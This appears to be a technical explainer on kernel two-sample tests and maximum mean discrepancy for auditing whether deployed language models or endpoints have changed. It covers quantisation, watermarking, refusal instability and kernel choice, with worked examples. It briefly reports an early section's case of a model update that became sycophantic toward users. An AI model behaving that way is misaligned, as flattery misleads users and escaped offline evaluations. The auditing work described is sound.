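# Kernel two-sample tests for detecting behavioural differences between AI models

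## What does it mean to test whether two models behave alike?

A kernel two-sample test is a statistical procedure for judging whether two samples of data could have come from the same probability distribution. Machine-learning researchers developed it in the 2000s for data such as gene measurements and database records, and have more recently applied it to AI models. In that case, one sample contains texts from a reference model, which serves as the standard, and the other contains texts from the model being tested. The result indicates whether the two samples differ by more than chance would explain.

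A developer who has trained a new checkpoint (a saved version of a model) wants to know how it differs from the old one. In 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that turned out to be sycophantic, or too ready to agree with its users, although the company's offline evaluations "generally looked good" and the users in its trials seemed to like the model. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) also compares a model before and after a change. A language model describes a possible difference, and a statistical test checks that description on fresh outputs.

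Customers who pay for an open-weight model such as Meta's Llama often use it through an endpoint, a model that a provider serves over the internet and that customers see only through its answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) point out in *Model Equality Testing* that the provider may have quantised the model (stored its weights at lower precision to save money), added a watermark or trained it further, possibly without telling anyone. A test for these changes uses the published weights as the reference. An endpoint can also change over time, and a test for that uses its own earlier answers as the reference. Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) note in *You've Changed* that a silent update can force developers to rewrite prompts they had tuned to the old model.

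Safety testing raises a similar problem, because the version tested may not be the version released. The *Grok 4 Fast model card* (2025) reports that xAI ran all its evaluations on a "near-final release checkpoint". xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) reports results on the final deployed checkpoint unless otherwise stated, but the outside evaluators who tested the refusal policy had an early snapshot. This doesn't imply that the released models behave differently, but someone with access to both versions could check by comparing samples from each.

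### One prompt, many answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole completion, the output that the model returns for a prompt. So for each prompt x, the model defines a probability distribution P(y | x) over all possible completions y, and each answer is one draw from that distribution.

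A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At temperature 1 the software uses the model's probabilities as they stand. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token, which should give the same text every time but often doesn't. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports drawing 1,000 completions at temperature 0 from one large Qwen model with the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" and getting 80 different texts. All the completions were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The texts differed because servers group requests into batches, and the size of a batch changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. When the researchers replaced the routines responsible, all 1,000 completions were identical. Most endpoints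 have no such fix, so even at temperature 0 a user is sampling from a distribution of texts.

Whether a model refuses a harmful prompt can change from one sample to the next. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, 20 times each, varying the temperature and the random seed. A second language model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or compliance. The label changed at least once for 18 to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model. Some of these changes were noise in the labelling. Larsen attributes at least 9 of the 81 changes in one model at temperature 0 to the labelling model alone. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the verdict from all the samples only 92.5% of the time.

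### What an average hides

Asking many questions and averaging the results makes the measurement steadier, but it also throws most of the distribution away. Take two models and two prompts, equally likely, with these invented refusal rates:

| | Question about medication | Question about picking locks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| Tested model | 50% | 10% | 30% |

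The average refusal rate is unchanged, but a patient asking about a dose will notice the difference immediately. Comparing refusal rates for each prompt would reveal this swap, but not a case where both models refuse equally often on every prompt and one explains where to find help while the other just ends the conversation.

The same cancellation occurs in real scores. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a small Qwen model made 90 judgments about legal documents under each of two forms of the request. It got 68 right both times, but nine answers changed: four from wrong to right, four from right to wrong, and one from one wrong answer to another.

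Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found this on a larger scale when they compared quantised models with the originals. Across six quantisation schemes and seven benchmarks, accuracy changed by no more than 2%, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped between right and wrong. Accuracy changed so little because the flips in each direction nearly cancelled out. Their explanation is that a model's wrong answers tend to be close calls, where the two most likely options have similar probabilities, so a small disturbance changes them more easily than it changes right answers. With four options, a wrong answer that changes has roughly a one in three chance of becoming correct. Right answers are more numerous but change less easily, so the numbers of gains and losses are about equal.

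Unrelated models differ more. Yang and Wang (2026) report in *Benchmark Illusion* that models with similar accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 multiple-choice questions, gave different answers to between 16% and 66% of the questions. They also had eight models rescore pupils' essays from a published trial of a literacy programme. The programme's estimated benefit ranged from 0.19 to 0.35 depending on the model, compared with 0.44 using the original human grades.

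Accuracy is still useful, and Dutta and colleagues concede that a user whose task closely matches the benchmark may need no other measure. But equal scores are weak evidence that one model can replace another, and open-ended text may have no score to compare.

### The two hypotheses

Comparing whole distributions needs an exact statement of what "the same" means, and Gao and colleagues supply one. The auditor chooses a prompt distribution, π: a set of prompts and the probability of drawing each. In their main experiments this was 25 short passages from Wikipedia in five languages, all equally likely, which the model had to continue. The auditor draws a prompt x from π, sends it to a model and records the pair (x, y). With the reference model that pair has probability π(x)P(y | x), and with the tested model, whose distribution is Q, it has probability π(x)Q(y | x). These are the joint distributions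 of prompts and completions, and the test has to choose between two hypotheses about them:

- Null hypothesis, H₀: π(x)P(y | x) = π(x)Q(y | x) for every prompt x and completion y.
- Alternative hypothesis, H₁: the two sides differ for at least one pair.

Because the prompt distribution π appears on both sides, the null hypothesis reduces to P(y | x) = Q(y | x) for every prompt x that the auditor might draw. It doesn't cover other prompts, so two models that continue Wikipedia articles identically could still differ completely on requests for medical advice.

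The sampling settings are part of the definition too. Raising the temperature changes P even though the weights stay the same, so both models need the same settings and the same length limit. Testing an endpoint also includes whatever the provider has added around the model. xAI serves Grok 4 Fast with a fixed opening instruction about its safety policy and with input filters, so a test of that endpoint compares the model, instruction and filters as a whole against the reference.

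### Two batches of 250 answers

Suppose an auditor collects 250 answers from each model, drawing a new prompt for every answer, and counts refusals. The reference model refuses 50 times (20%) and the tested model 70 times (28%). Two batches from the same model would rarely contain exactly the same number of refusals, so the auditor needs to know how often chance alone would produce a gap of 20 or more refusals. Under the standard test for two proportions, that probability is about 3.6%.

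That figure is the p-value, which is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true. People often misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true, as Dima and colleagues do when explaining their own test. A p-value of 0.036 does not mean that there is a 3.6% chance that the models are the same, because that chance would also depend on how likely a change was before the test.

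To turn the p-value into a decision, the auditor fixes a significance level α in advance and declares a difference if the p-value is at or below it. The auditor in the example declares a difference at α = 0.05 but not at the stricter α = 0.01. The significance level caps the false positive rate, which is the probability of declaring a difference when there is none (a Type I error). These errors accumulate in routine monitoring, so someone who tests an unchanged endpoint every week at α = 0.05 should expect two or three false alarms a year.

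Power is the probability of declaring a difference when there is one, and it has no single value, because it depends on the size and kind of the difference and on the number of answers. If the true refusal rates are 20% and 28%, two batches of 250 give the test in the example a power of about 55% at α = 0.05, little better than a coin toss. Batches of 1,000 raise it to about 99%. (Readers who go back to the standard reference, Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, will find a slip there: one sentence defines power as the probability of wrongly accepting the null hypothesis. That is the probability of a miss, and power is one minus it.)

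A test that finds no difference has not shown that the models are equal. Gretton and colleagues give an argument for this that applies to every test, adapted here to language models. Suppose we draw 62,500 (250²) completions from a reference model and build a second model that answers by picking from them at random, with repeats allowed. In about three of every five batches of 250 answers from the second model, no completion is picked twice. No test can distinguish such a batch from 250 fresh answers from the reference model, even though the second model can produce only 62,500 texts. Any guarantee of detecting a difference at a fixed sample size therefore depends on an assumption about what kind of difference to expect.

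### Why exact matches are too rare to count

The refusal count has the same weakness as an average, since it reduces each answer to yes or no. The textbook way to compare whole distributions over a list of categories is to count how often each category occurs in each sample, as Pearson's chi-squared test does. This works for multiple-choice letters, but in free text every distinct string is a category. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so there are around 10²⁵⁵ possible 50-token sequences. Most are gibberish with almost no probability, but the plausible ones still vastly outnumber any sample an auditor could collect.

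At temperature 1, 500 long answers, 250 in each sample, may well all be different strings. One classical statistic in the comparison by Gao and colleagues adds up the absolute differences between each string's counts in the two samples, then divides by the number of answers per sample. When no string repeats, every difference is 1, so the statistic is 500/250 = 2, whether the samples came from one model or from two models with nothing in common. A variant of the chi-squared statistic in the same comparison is 0 in both cases. These tests would start to work with enough data for strings to repeat, but the amount needed grows very quickly with the length of the text.

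One approach is to measure some feature of each text and compare the measurements. Dima and colleagues score generated reviews and news stories for properties such as emotional tone and variety of vocabulary, then apply the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions of a single number. This takes little computation and the results are easy to interpret, but it misses changes that don't affect the chosen features. Each added feature also adds another chance of a false alarm, which the auditor has to correct for. Many endpoints return only text, but where one also returns the probabilities behind its answers, an auditor can compare those instead. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) does this using only the first token of each response.

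A kernel is a function that scores how similar two outputs are, so two answers can count as nearly alike without matching exactly. Most kernel tests are based on the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic that compares how similar outputs are within each sample with how similar they are between the two samples.

### From gene data to language models

The method grew out of work on biological data by Karsten Borgwardt, Arthur Gretton and others in 2006. The same year, *A Kernel Method for the Two-Sample-Problem*, by Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, set out the general test and applied it to brain recordings, database field matching and gene activity measurements. One of its comparisons, between healthy and tumour tissue, resembles the situation with text because each observation had 12,600 dimensions and each sample had only 25 observations. At α = 0.05, the multivariate t-test, a classical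 comparison of averages, missed the difference in all 1,000 repetitions. The best kernel test missed it in 0.8% of them, and an older test that links neighbouring points into a tree missed it in 2.8%. The 2012 paper gathered the theory into the form that later work cites.

Gao and colleagues brought the test to language models in 2024 and named the problem "model equality testing". Later methods for auditing an endpoint include *API-TAIL* (2026), which measures how probable the endpoint's answers are under the model the provider claims to serve, and so requires a copy of that model. The kernel test needs only samples from both models, which is why, according to *DiFR* (2025), it can work on an endpoint that exposes neither its weights nor its probabilities.

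## How does the maximum mean discrepancy turn two sets of outputs into one number?

With three answers from each model, the whole calculation can be done by hand. Suppose a reference model, A, and a tested model, B, answer the same prompt as follows:

| Model A | Model B |
|---|---|
| yes I can | no I can |
| yes I will | no we can |
| yes we can | no I will |

The Hamming kernel counts the positions at which two completions have the same token. Here each completion has three tokens, one per word, so dividing the count by three gives identical completions a score of 1. "Yes I can" and "yes I will" match in two of the three positions, so they score 2/3. "Yes I will" and "no we can" don't match in any position, so they score 0.

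### Averaging the features

A kernel is more than a similarity score, because it must equal an inner product of features. There has to be a feature map φ that turns each output z into a list of numbers φ(z), such that multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products gives the kernel:

k(z, z′) = ⟨φ(z), φ(z′)⟩

Gao and colleagues write out the feature map of the Hamming kernel. It turns a completion into a list with one entry for each combination of position and token. An entry is 1 if the completion has that token at that position and 0 otherwise. Two completions have a 1 in the same entry only where their tokens match, so the inner product of their lists counts the matches. Dividing the kernel by three means dividing each entry by √3. For 50-token completions in Llama 3's vocabulary, the list has about 6.4 million entries, but a program can count the matches without building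 it.

Some similarity scores have no feature map. A symmetric score k has one if it is positive definite, which means that for any outputs z₁, …, zᵣ and any real numbers c₁, …, cᵣ, the sum of cᵢcⱼk(zᵢ, zⱼ) over all i and j is never negative. Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2013) cite this theorem in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*. It lets researchers define a kernel directly on text without specifying the features.

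The mean embedding of a model's distribution P is the average feature list of its outputs, μ_P = E[φ(z)], where E stands for the average over the distribution. With the Hamming kernel it records how often each token occurs at each position. The six answers give these estimates, before the division by √3:

| | yes (1st) | no (1st) | I (2nd) | we (2nd) | can (3rd) | will (3rd) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
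| Model A | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

MMD² is the squared distance between the two mean embeddings:

MMD²(P, Q) = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖²

The rows differ by 1 in the first column, by −1 in the second and by 0 in the others. All of this difference comes from the first word. The squared differences add up to 2, which becomes 2/3 after scaling.

### Comparing pairs instead

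Most kernels have too many features to average like this, and some have infinitely many. Expanding the square removes the need for them. Just as (p − q)² = p² + q² − 2pq, the squared distance equals ⟨μ_P, μ_P⟩ + ⟨μ_Q, μ_Q⟩ − 2⟨μ_P, μ_Q⟩. The inner product of two averages is the average of the inner products, and each of those is a kernel value. So if a and a′ are independent outputs from the reference model, and b and b′ are independent outputs from the tested model:

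MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2E[k(a, b)]

This is the average similarity within each model's outputs, added together, minus twice the average similarity between the models. Model A's three pairs score 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, an average of 5/9, and so do Model B's. The nine pairs between the models score as follows:

| | no I can | no we can | no I will |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes I can | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
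| yes I will | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 |
| yes we can | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |

They add up to 10/3, so the between-set average is 10/27. The result is 5/9 + 5/9 − 20/27 = 10/27, or about 0.37.

### Why there are two answers

The same six completions have now given both 2/3 and 10/27. Both are estimates of the true MMD², which depends on all the answers the models could give. They differ because averaging the features implicitly compares every completion with itself as well as with the others, and a completion always matches itself perfectly. With n outputs from one model and m from the other, the biased estimate includes these self-comparisons:

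MMD²_b = (1/n²) Σᵢ,ⱼ k(aᵢ, aⱼ) + (1/m²) Σᵢ,ⱼ k(bᵢ, bⱼ) − (2/nm) Σᵢ,ⱼ k(aᵢ, bⱼ)

The unbiased estimate leaves them out and divides by the number of pairs that remain:

MMD²_u = (1/n(n−1)) Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(aᵢ, aⱼ) + (1/m(m−1)) Σᵢ≠ⱼ k(bᵢ, bⱼ) − (2/nm) Σᵢ,ⱼ k(aᵢ, bⱼ)

In the example, including self-comparisons raises each within-set average from 5/9 to 19/27, so the biased estimate is 19/27 + 19/27 − 20/27 = 2/3. *FastMMD* (2014) gives the general relation between the two estimates. When both samples have n outputs and every output scores 1 with itself, the biased estimate is higher by (2 − w_A − w_B)/n, where w_A and w_B are the within-set averages without self-comparisons. The difference is 8/27 in the example, but it would be only 0.0036 with 250 answers from each model and the same within-set averages.

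The true MMD² is a squared distance and can't be negative, but the unbiased estimate can. Suppose Model B had returned the same three answers as Model A. The within-set averages would still be 5/9, because they leave out self-comparisons. The between-set average would include three perfect matches and rise to 19/27. The unbiased estimate would then be 10/9 − 38/27 = −8/27, while the biased one would be 0. When the models are identical, any unbiased estimate has a long-run average of zero, so if it is sometimes positive, it must sometimes be negative.

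Gretton and colleagues also give a shorter unbiased formula for samples of equal size, which skips the comparison of each aᵢ with the bᵢ at the same position in the other list. This makes the estimate slightly noisier and dependent on the order of the answers. In the example, it gives 2/9, or 2/3 if Model B's last two answers are swapped.

*Signature Maximum Mean Discrepancy Two-Sample Statistical Tests* (2025), which applies the method to time series, reports that the biased estimate sometimes works better in a test. However, the choice of estimate makes no difference if the samples are equal in size and the auditor sets the threshold by shuffling the model labels. Shuffling leaves the total similarity over all pairs unchanged, so any increase within the sets is matched by an equal decrease between them. Both estimates therefore rank the shuffles in the same order. The choice can matter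 when the samples differ in size or the threshold comes from another method. The unbiased estimate is better for reporting how far apart two models are, because the biased estimate is almost always above zero even for identical models.

Neither 0.37 nor 0.67 means much on its own. Without the division by three, the unbiased estimate would have been 10/9, so values are comparable only if they come from the same kernel. To judge whether a value is larger than chance would produce, the test compares it with a threshold.

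An audit with many prompts needs one more rule. Gao and colleagues set the kernel to zero for two completions of different prompts, so that an answer about French history never counts as similar or dissimilar to an answer about banking. With 25 equally likely prompts, two independent draws share a prompt one time in 25, so the overall MMD² is the average of the 25 separate values, divided by 25. (The formula in their paper omits this last division, which affects the scale but not the outcome of the test.)

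### Where the "maximum" comes from

The name comes from an equivalent definition. Take a function f that assigns a score to every output, and compare the two models' average scores. If f is 1 for refusals and 0 for everything else, for example, the difference is the gap in refusal rates. The maximum mean discrepancy is the largest difference that any function in an allowed set F can produce:

MMD(P, Q) = max over f in F of (E[f(a)] − E[f(b)])

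(Strictly this is a supremum, since some sets of functions only approach their largest value.)

The set F must not be too large. If it contained every function with values between −1 and 1, an auditor with 500 different strings could choose the function that is 1 on each of the reference model's answers and −1 on each of the tested model's. The difference between the two averages would then be 2 even if the models were identical, just as it is for the classical statistic based on string counts.

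A kernel test uses only weighted sums of the features, f(z) = ⟨w, φ(z)⟩, where the list of weights w has length (or norm) at most 1. Without this limit, multiplying f by 1,000 would multiply the difference by 1,000. The limit also forces similar outputs to have similar scores, because f(z) and f(z′) can't differ by more than the distance between φ(z) and φ(z′).

For such a function, the difference in averages is ⟨w, μ_P − μ_Q⟩. This is largest when w points in the same direction as μ_P − μ_Q. The difference then equals the distance between the mean embeddings, so the two definitions agree. The function that gives this largest difference is called the witness function. In the example, it puts equal and opposite weights on "yes" and "no" in first position and ignores the other words. It assigns about 0.41 to each of Model A's answers and −0.41 to each of Model B's. The difference is 0.82, and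 its square is the biased estimate, 2/3. Auditors also use the witness function to find the outputs that differ.

Other sets of functions lead to other well-known distances. For distributions of a single number, Gretton and colleagues note that the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the maximum over functions whose total rise and fall is at most 1. With kernels, the maximum has an exact formula, so nobody has to search for the best function.

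### What a characteristic kernel guarantees

If two models have the same output distribution, MMD² is zero whatever the kernel, but with some kernels it can also be zero when the distributions differ. Suppose an agent has to tidy a server. One version replies "keep backups" or "delete logs", each half the time, and another replies "keep logs" or "delete backups", each half the time. Both versions use "keep" and "delete" equally often as the first word, and "logs" and "backups" equally often as the second. Their mean embeddings under the Hamming kernel are therefore identical and MMD² is exactly zero, although the two versions never give the same reply and only one ever deletes the backups. With that kernel, no amount of data would reveal the difference.

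A kernel is characteristic if MMD² is zero only when the two distributions are identical. *Kernel Mean Embedding of Distributions* (2016) explains that, with such a kernel, mapping a distribution to its mean embedding loses no information. For outputs represented as vectors, the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖z − z′‖²/2σ²) is characteristic, but a polynomial kernel of degree two is not, because its features include only the coordinates and their pairwise products. Two distributions with the same averages and variances but different tails can therefore have an MMD² of zero under the polynomial kernel.

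Papers often prove that a kernel is characteristic by showing that it is universal. A continuous kernel is universal if its functions, the weighted sums of features, can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. Gretton and colleagues prove that, on a compact space (roughly, one that is bounded and includes its edges), every universal kernel is characteristic. If two distributions differ, some continuous function has different averages under them, and a universal kernel has a function close enough to that one that its averages differ too. Some characteristic kernels aren't universal, and Sejdinovic and colleagues show how to construct them.

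With a characteristic kernel and a suitable threshold, the test's power to detect any fixed difference approaches 100% as the samples grow. This guarantee doesn't cover small samples. The one-hot kernel, which is 1 for two identical completions and 0 otherwise, is universal, and its MMD² is the sum over all possible texts of the squared difference in their probabilities. But the six completions in the example are all different, so every comparison within or between the sets gives 0, and so does the unbiased estimate.

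Smooth kernels on vectors have a similar limitation. *Hilbert space embeddings and metrics on probability measures* (2009) proves that, for a broad class of kernels, clearly different distributions can have an MMD arbitrarily close to zero. The proof uses distributions whose densities differ by rapid ripples, which a smooth kernel largely averages out. With a finite sample, such a small MMD can be indistinguishable from noise.

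So an auditor with a small sample may do better with a kernel that isn't characteristic, if its features match the likely changes. Gao and colleagues chose the Hamming kernel for this reason, and for most of the changes they tried it needed fewer samples than the one-hot kernel.

### Energy distance is the same thing

Statisticians arrived at a very similar test from another direction. The energy distance, which two groups introduced independently in 2004, uses distances between points where MMD² uses similarities:

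D(P, Q) = 2E‖a − b‖ − E‖a − a′‖ − E‖b − b′‖

Sejdinovic and colleagues proved that this is an MMD² in disguise. Write ρ(z, z′) for the distance between two points, choose any fixed point z₀, and define the distance-induced kernel

k(z, z′) = ½[ρ(z, z₀) + ρ(z′, z₀) − ρ(z, z′)]

Rearranging gives ρ(z, z′) = k(z, z) + k(z′, z′) − 2k(z, z′). Now substitute this into the energy distance. The between-model term contributes 2E[k(a, a)] + 2E[k(b, b)], and the two within-model terms subtract exactly the same amounts. What remains is

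D(P, Q) = 2E[k(a, a′)] + 2E[k(b, b′)] − 4E[k(a, b)] = 2 MMD²(P, Q)

and the choice of z₀ has dropped out. The proof needs the average distances to be finite and ρ to be of negative type, the condition that makes k positive definite. Ordinary Euclidean distance satisfies it.

The six completions can serve as a check, with the share of mismatched words as the distance. That share averages 17/27 between the models and 4/9 within each, so the energy distance is 34/27 − 8/9 = 10/27, the same as the unbiased MMD². (The factor of two disappears because the kernel induced by this distance is equivalent to half of the kernel in the example.)

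An auditor who turns completions into vectors and compares them with the energy distance is therefore running a kernel test, and can change the kernel to suit the problem. Using any exponent above 0 and up to 2 on the Euclidean distance also gives a valid kernel. With an exponent of 2, the statistic depends only on the difference between the two average vectors. Sejdinovic and colleagues found that other exponents can give a more powerful test than the usual choice of 1.

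### The cost of comparing every pair

The full estimate compares every output with every other. Two samples of 250 outputs each need 124,750 comparisons, which a computer can do quickly. But doubling the sample size roughly quadruples the number of comparisons, so two samples of 262,144 need about 137 billion. The computing time also depends on the kernel. Gao and colleagues found that a kernel that counts all shared substrings was so slow that they based its p-values on 100 simulations instead of 1,000.

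With the Hamming kernel, a program can compute the maximum mean discrepancy exactly in time proportional to the number of outputs. In one pass through each sample, it counts how often each token appears at each position. It computes the biased estimate from those frequencies, then subtracts the comparisons of outputs with themselves to get the unbiased estimate. Kernels with infinitely many features, such as the Gaussian, need an approximation to achieve the same scaling.

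The fastest approximation, from Gretton and colleagues, takes the outputs in successive groups of two from each model, computes k(a₁, a₂) + k(b₁, b₂) − k(a₁, b₂) − k(a₂, b₁) for each group, and averages the results. It can process a stream of outputs without storing them, but it is much noisier because it ignores most of the pairs. In the example, the first two answers from each model give 2/3 and the last two give −2/3. More data can make up for the noise, which is practical for someone with millions of logged outputs but expensive for an auditor who pays for every completion.

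A compromise proposed in *B-tests* (2013) is to divide the samples into blocks, compute the full estimate within each block and average the results. "Incomplete" estimates use a selection of pairs from the whole sample. *Compress Then Test* (Domingo-Enrich, Dwivedi and Mackey, 2023) calculates how much sensitivity these methods lose. With n outputs per model, the full test can detect an MMD of around n^(−1/2), while blocks of size B can detect only around (Bn)^(−1/4). For 10,000 outputs and blocks of 100, the number of comparisons falls by a factor of 100, but, ignoring constant factors, the smallest detectable MMD rises from about 0.01 to about 0.03. Matching the full test's sensitivity would again require time quadratic in n.

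Another approach keeps all the outputs and approximates the kernel. If the kernel depends only on the difference between two vectors, as the Gaussian does, it equals the average of cos(ω·(z − z′)) over random frequencies ω. A few hundred random frequencies therefore give each output a short list of features, which a program can average directly. This method requires text to be represented as vectors. Choi and Kim (2024), in *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features*, found that for any fixed number of frequencies, the test detects infinitely many pairs of different distributions hardly more often than its false positive rate, even with unlimited data. The number of frequencies therefore has to grow with the sample size. If it does, and the distributions are smooth enough, the test can match the full test's sensitivity guarantees in less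 than quadratic time.

In *A Scalable Nyström-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations*, Chatalic, Letizia and colleagues (2025) choose a set of landmark outputs from the pooled samples and describe every output by its similarity to those landmarks. The outputs therefore don't have to be vectors and can be strings. The approximation misses any difference that the landmarks' features don't cover, so the choice of landmarks matters. Picking uniformly at random usually requires many landmarks, so Chatalic and colleagues instead favour outputs that contribute most to the variety of the data.

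Compress Then Test shrinks the samples before computing MMD. It divides each sample into bins and replaces each bin with a coreset, a much smaller set of points chosen to keep the average features nearly unchanged. In experiments with 262,144 points per sample, Domingo-Enrich and colleagues reduced bins of 16,384 points to 1,024 and matched the power of the full test about 200 times faster. The data were simulated vectors and small images of handwritten characters, not text. The theory guarantees near-linear running time only when extreme values are rare, and the savings are smaller for heavy-tailed data. Compression also takes time, so block and incomplete estimates can be faster on small samples. An audit with a few hundred completions per model needs none of these shortcuts.

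## Which kernel should compare pieces of text or actions?

A kernel test can detect a difference between two models only if that difference changes the average of some feature, so choosing a kernel means deciding which differences count. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, give the example of a model that words one recommendation in two ways: "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy". Seven kernels would score this pair as follows, treating each word as a token and ignoring capitals:

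| Kernel | k(y, y′) | Features it averages | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | 1 if y = y′, otherwise 0 | Each complete text | 0 |
| All-substrings | Σₛ nₛ(y) nₛ(y′) | Counts of every run of tokens | 6 |
| Hamming | Σᵢ 1{yᵢ = y′ᵢ} | Each token at each position | 0 |
| Levenshtein | exp(−d(y, y′)) | No simple list | 0.02 |
| Embedding | κ(e(y), e(y′)) | Features of a vector that represents the text | High |
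| Category | 1 if c(y) = c(y′), otherwise 0 | Each category | 1 |
| Pass/fail | r(y) r(y′) | Whether the output passes a check | 1 if both pass |

Here nₛ(y) is the number of times the run of tokens s occurs in y, and d(y, y′) is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. The function e turns a text into a vector, c assigns it to a category, and r is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail.

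Suppose one version of the model always gives the first answer and another always gives the second. MMD² is as large as it can be with the one-hot or Hamming kernel, but zero with a category kernel that compares only the recommended treatment. A patient gets the same advice from both versions, but a customer checking whether a provider has altered the model would want to know about the change.

### Kernels that compare the words

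The one-hot kernel can in principle detect any difference, but it gives no information until whole texts start to repeat. The all-substrings kernel instead counts every run of consecutive tokens that two completions share, wherever the runs occur, so the two answers above score 6 for "targeted radiation therapy" and the shorter runs inside it. Gao and colleagues note that this kernel is also universal, so with enough data it would reveal any difference. But it gives much more weight to repetitive text. A completion that repeats one token 50 times scores 42,925 with itself, compared with 1,275 for a completion of the same length with no repeats. Rescaling the kernel so that every completion scores 1 with itself corrects for this.

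Since the Hamming kernel's features record whether token v stands at position i, its MMD² is a sum of squared differences in frequency:

MMD²(P, Q) = Σᵢ Σᵥ [P(yᵢ = v) − Q(yᵢ = v)]²

This is why the kernel couldn't separate the two server-tidying agents described earlier. The same failure occurs with just two tokens, A and B. Suppose model P outputs AA or BB with equal probability, and model Q outputs AB or BA with equal probability. In both models, each token appears in each position half the time, so every term in the sum is zero.

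Comparing pairs of answers also gives MMD² = 0. Two independent answers from P match in both positions or in neither, with equal chance, so their average score is 1. The average within Q is also 1. An answer from P and an answer from Q always match in exactly one position, so their average score is 1 too, and MMD² = 1 + 1 − 2 × 1 = 0. With the one-hot kernel, MMD² = 4 × (½)² = 1, because the probability of each of the four texts differs by ½ between P and Q.

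This pattern could arise if a model's verdicts stopped matching its explanations while each verdict and each explanation stayed as common as before. Real changes rarely leave every frequency exactly the same, so the test can usually still detect them, but with less power.

Exponentiating the Hamming distance lets the kernel detect differences in token combinations that the plain sum misses. If d_H is the number of positions where two texts differ, exp(−λd_H) is a product with one factor per position, and multiplying it out gives features for combinations of tokens at different positions. With λ = 1, MMD² in the AA/BB example is (1 − e⁻¹)², or about 0.40. *Kernel-Based Evaluation of Conditional Biological Sequence Models* (2025) uses this kernel divided by the lengths of both sequences. The functions of this length-divided kernel can single out any individual sequence, so MMD² is zero only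 if every sequence has the same probability under both distributions.

However, the score shrinks very quickly as more positions differ. With λ = 1, two 50-token completions that differ in 30 positions score about 10⁻¹³, so the kernel does little more than detect exact matches.

The Levenshtein kernel has the same problem, although the distance behind it suits text better. If one model starts its answer with an extra "Sure", every later token moves by one position, and the Hamming kernel may find no matches. The Levenshtein distance counts the extra word as a single edit. *Supervised Metric Learning with Generalization Guarantees* (2013) also notes that kernels built from edit distances are not guaranteed to be positive definite. Without that property, the statistic is no longer a squared distance between averages. Shuffling the model labels would still give a correct threshold, because that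 method works for any statistic.

### Matching the prompts

Gao and colleagues compare only completions of the same prompt, as described earlier. They do this by multiplying the text kernel, written k̃ here, by a factor that is 1 when the prompts match and 0 otherwise:

k((x, y), (x′, y′)) = 1{x = x′} k̃(y, y′)

The factor gives each prompt its own copy of the features. In the mean embedding, the block for prompt x is π(x) times the average features of the answers to that prompt. Squaring the distance adds up the blocks:

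MMD² = Σₓ π(x)² MMD²ₓ

where MMD²ₓ compares the two models' answers to prompt x alone. With m equally likely prompts, this is the average of the separate values, divided by m. Otherwise, squaring favours the common prompts, and a prompt that is ten times as common counts a hundred times as much. Dividing the kernel by π(x) gives a true average over the prompt distribution.

The prompt factor matters for the two invented models with opposite refusal rates on medication and lock questions. If the kernel ignores the prompts and compares only whether each answer is a refusal, MMD² is zero because the models' average refusal rates are equal. With the factor, the gap of 0.4 on each prompt contributes to MMD², which is (½)² × 0.4² + (½)² × 0.4² = 0.08.

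### A contest on Wikipedia text

Gao and colleagues compared the kernels in simulated audits of five models from 2024: Mistral 7B and the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Each audit compared a reference model at 32-bit precision with a copy that was either quantised to 16, 8 or 4 bits or watermarked.

The prompts were the Wikipedia passages mentioned earlier, each 100 characters long, and the models continued them for up to 50 tokens at temperature 1. An audit drew an average of 10 completions for each of its 25 prompts, or 250 from each model. For each comparison, Gao and colleagues simulated 100 audits at α = 0.05 and counted how many declared a difference. They repeated this with ten sets of 25 prompts. To find the threshold, they drew 1,000 pairs of samples from the reference model and computed the statistic for each pair. (For the slow all-substrings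 kernel they simulated only 20 audits, so its results are less precise.)

The Hamming kernel had the highest median power across the four changes, at 77.4%, ahead of the one-hot and all-substrings kernels and two classical tests based on counts of exact texts. On Llama 3 8B, it detected the watermark and the 8-bit and 4-bit versions in 79% to 100% of audits. The one-hot kernel detected the same three changes in only 4% or 5% of audits on this task. The one-hot kernel's false positive rate was about 1%, well below the permitted 5%, presumably because its statistic was often exactly zero when no text repeated.

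The Levenshtein kernel, which Gao and colleagues tested on three of the models, had a power of 14% to 16% on Llama 3 8B, not far above its false positive rate of 7%. This is weak evidence against edit distance in general, because the kernel, exp(−d), treats almost all pairs of long completions as completely different. Dividing the distance by a larger scale, or bandwidth, might help.

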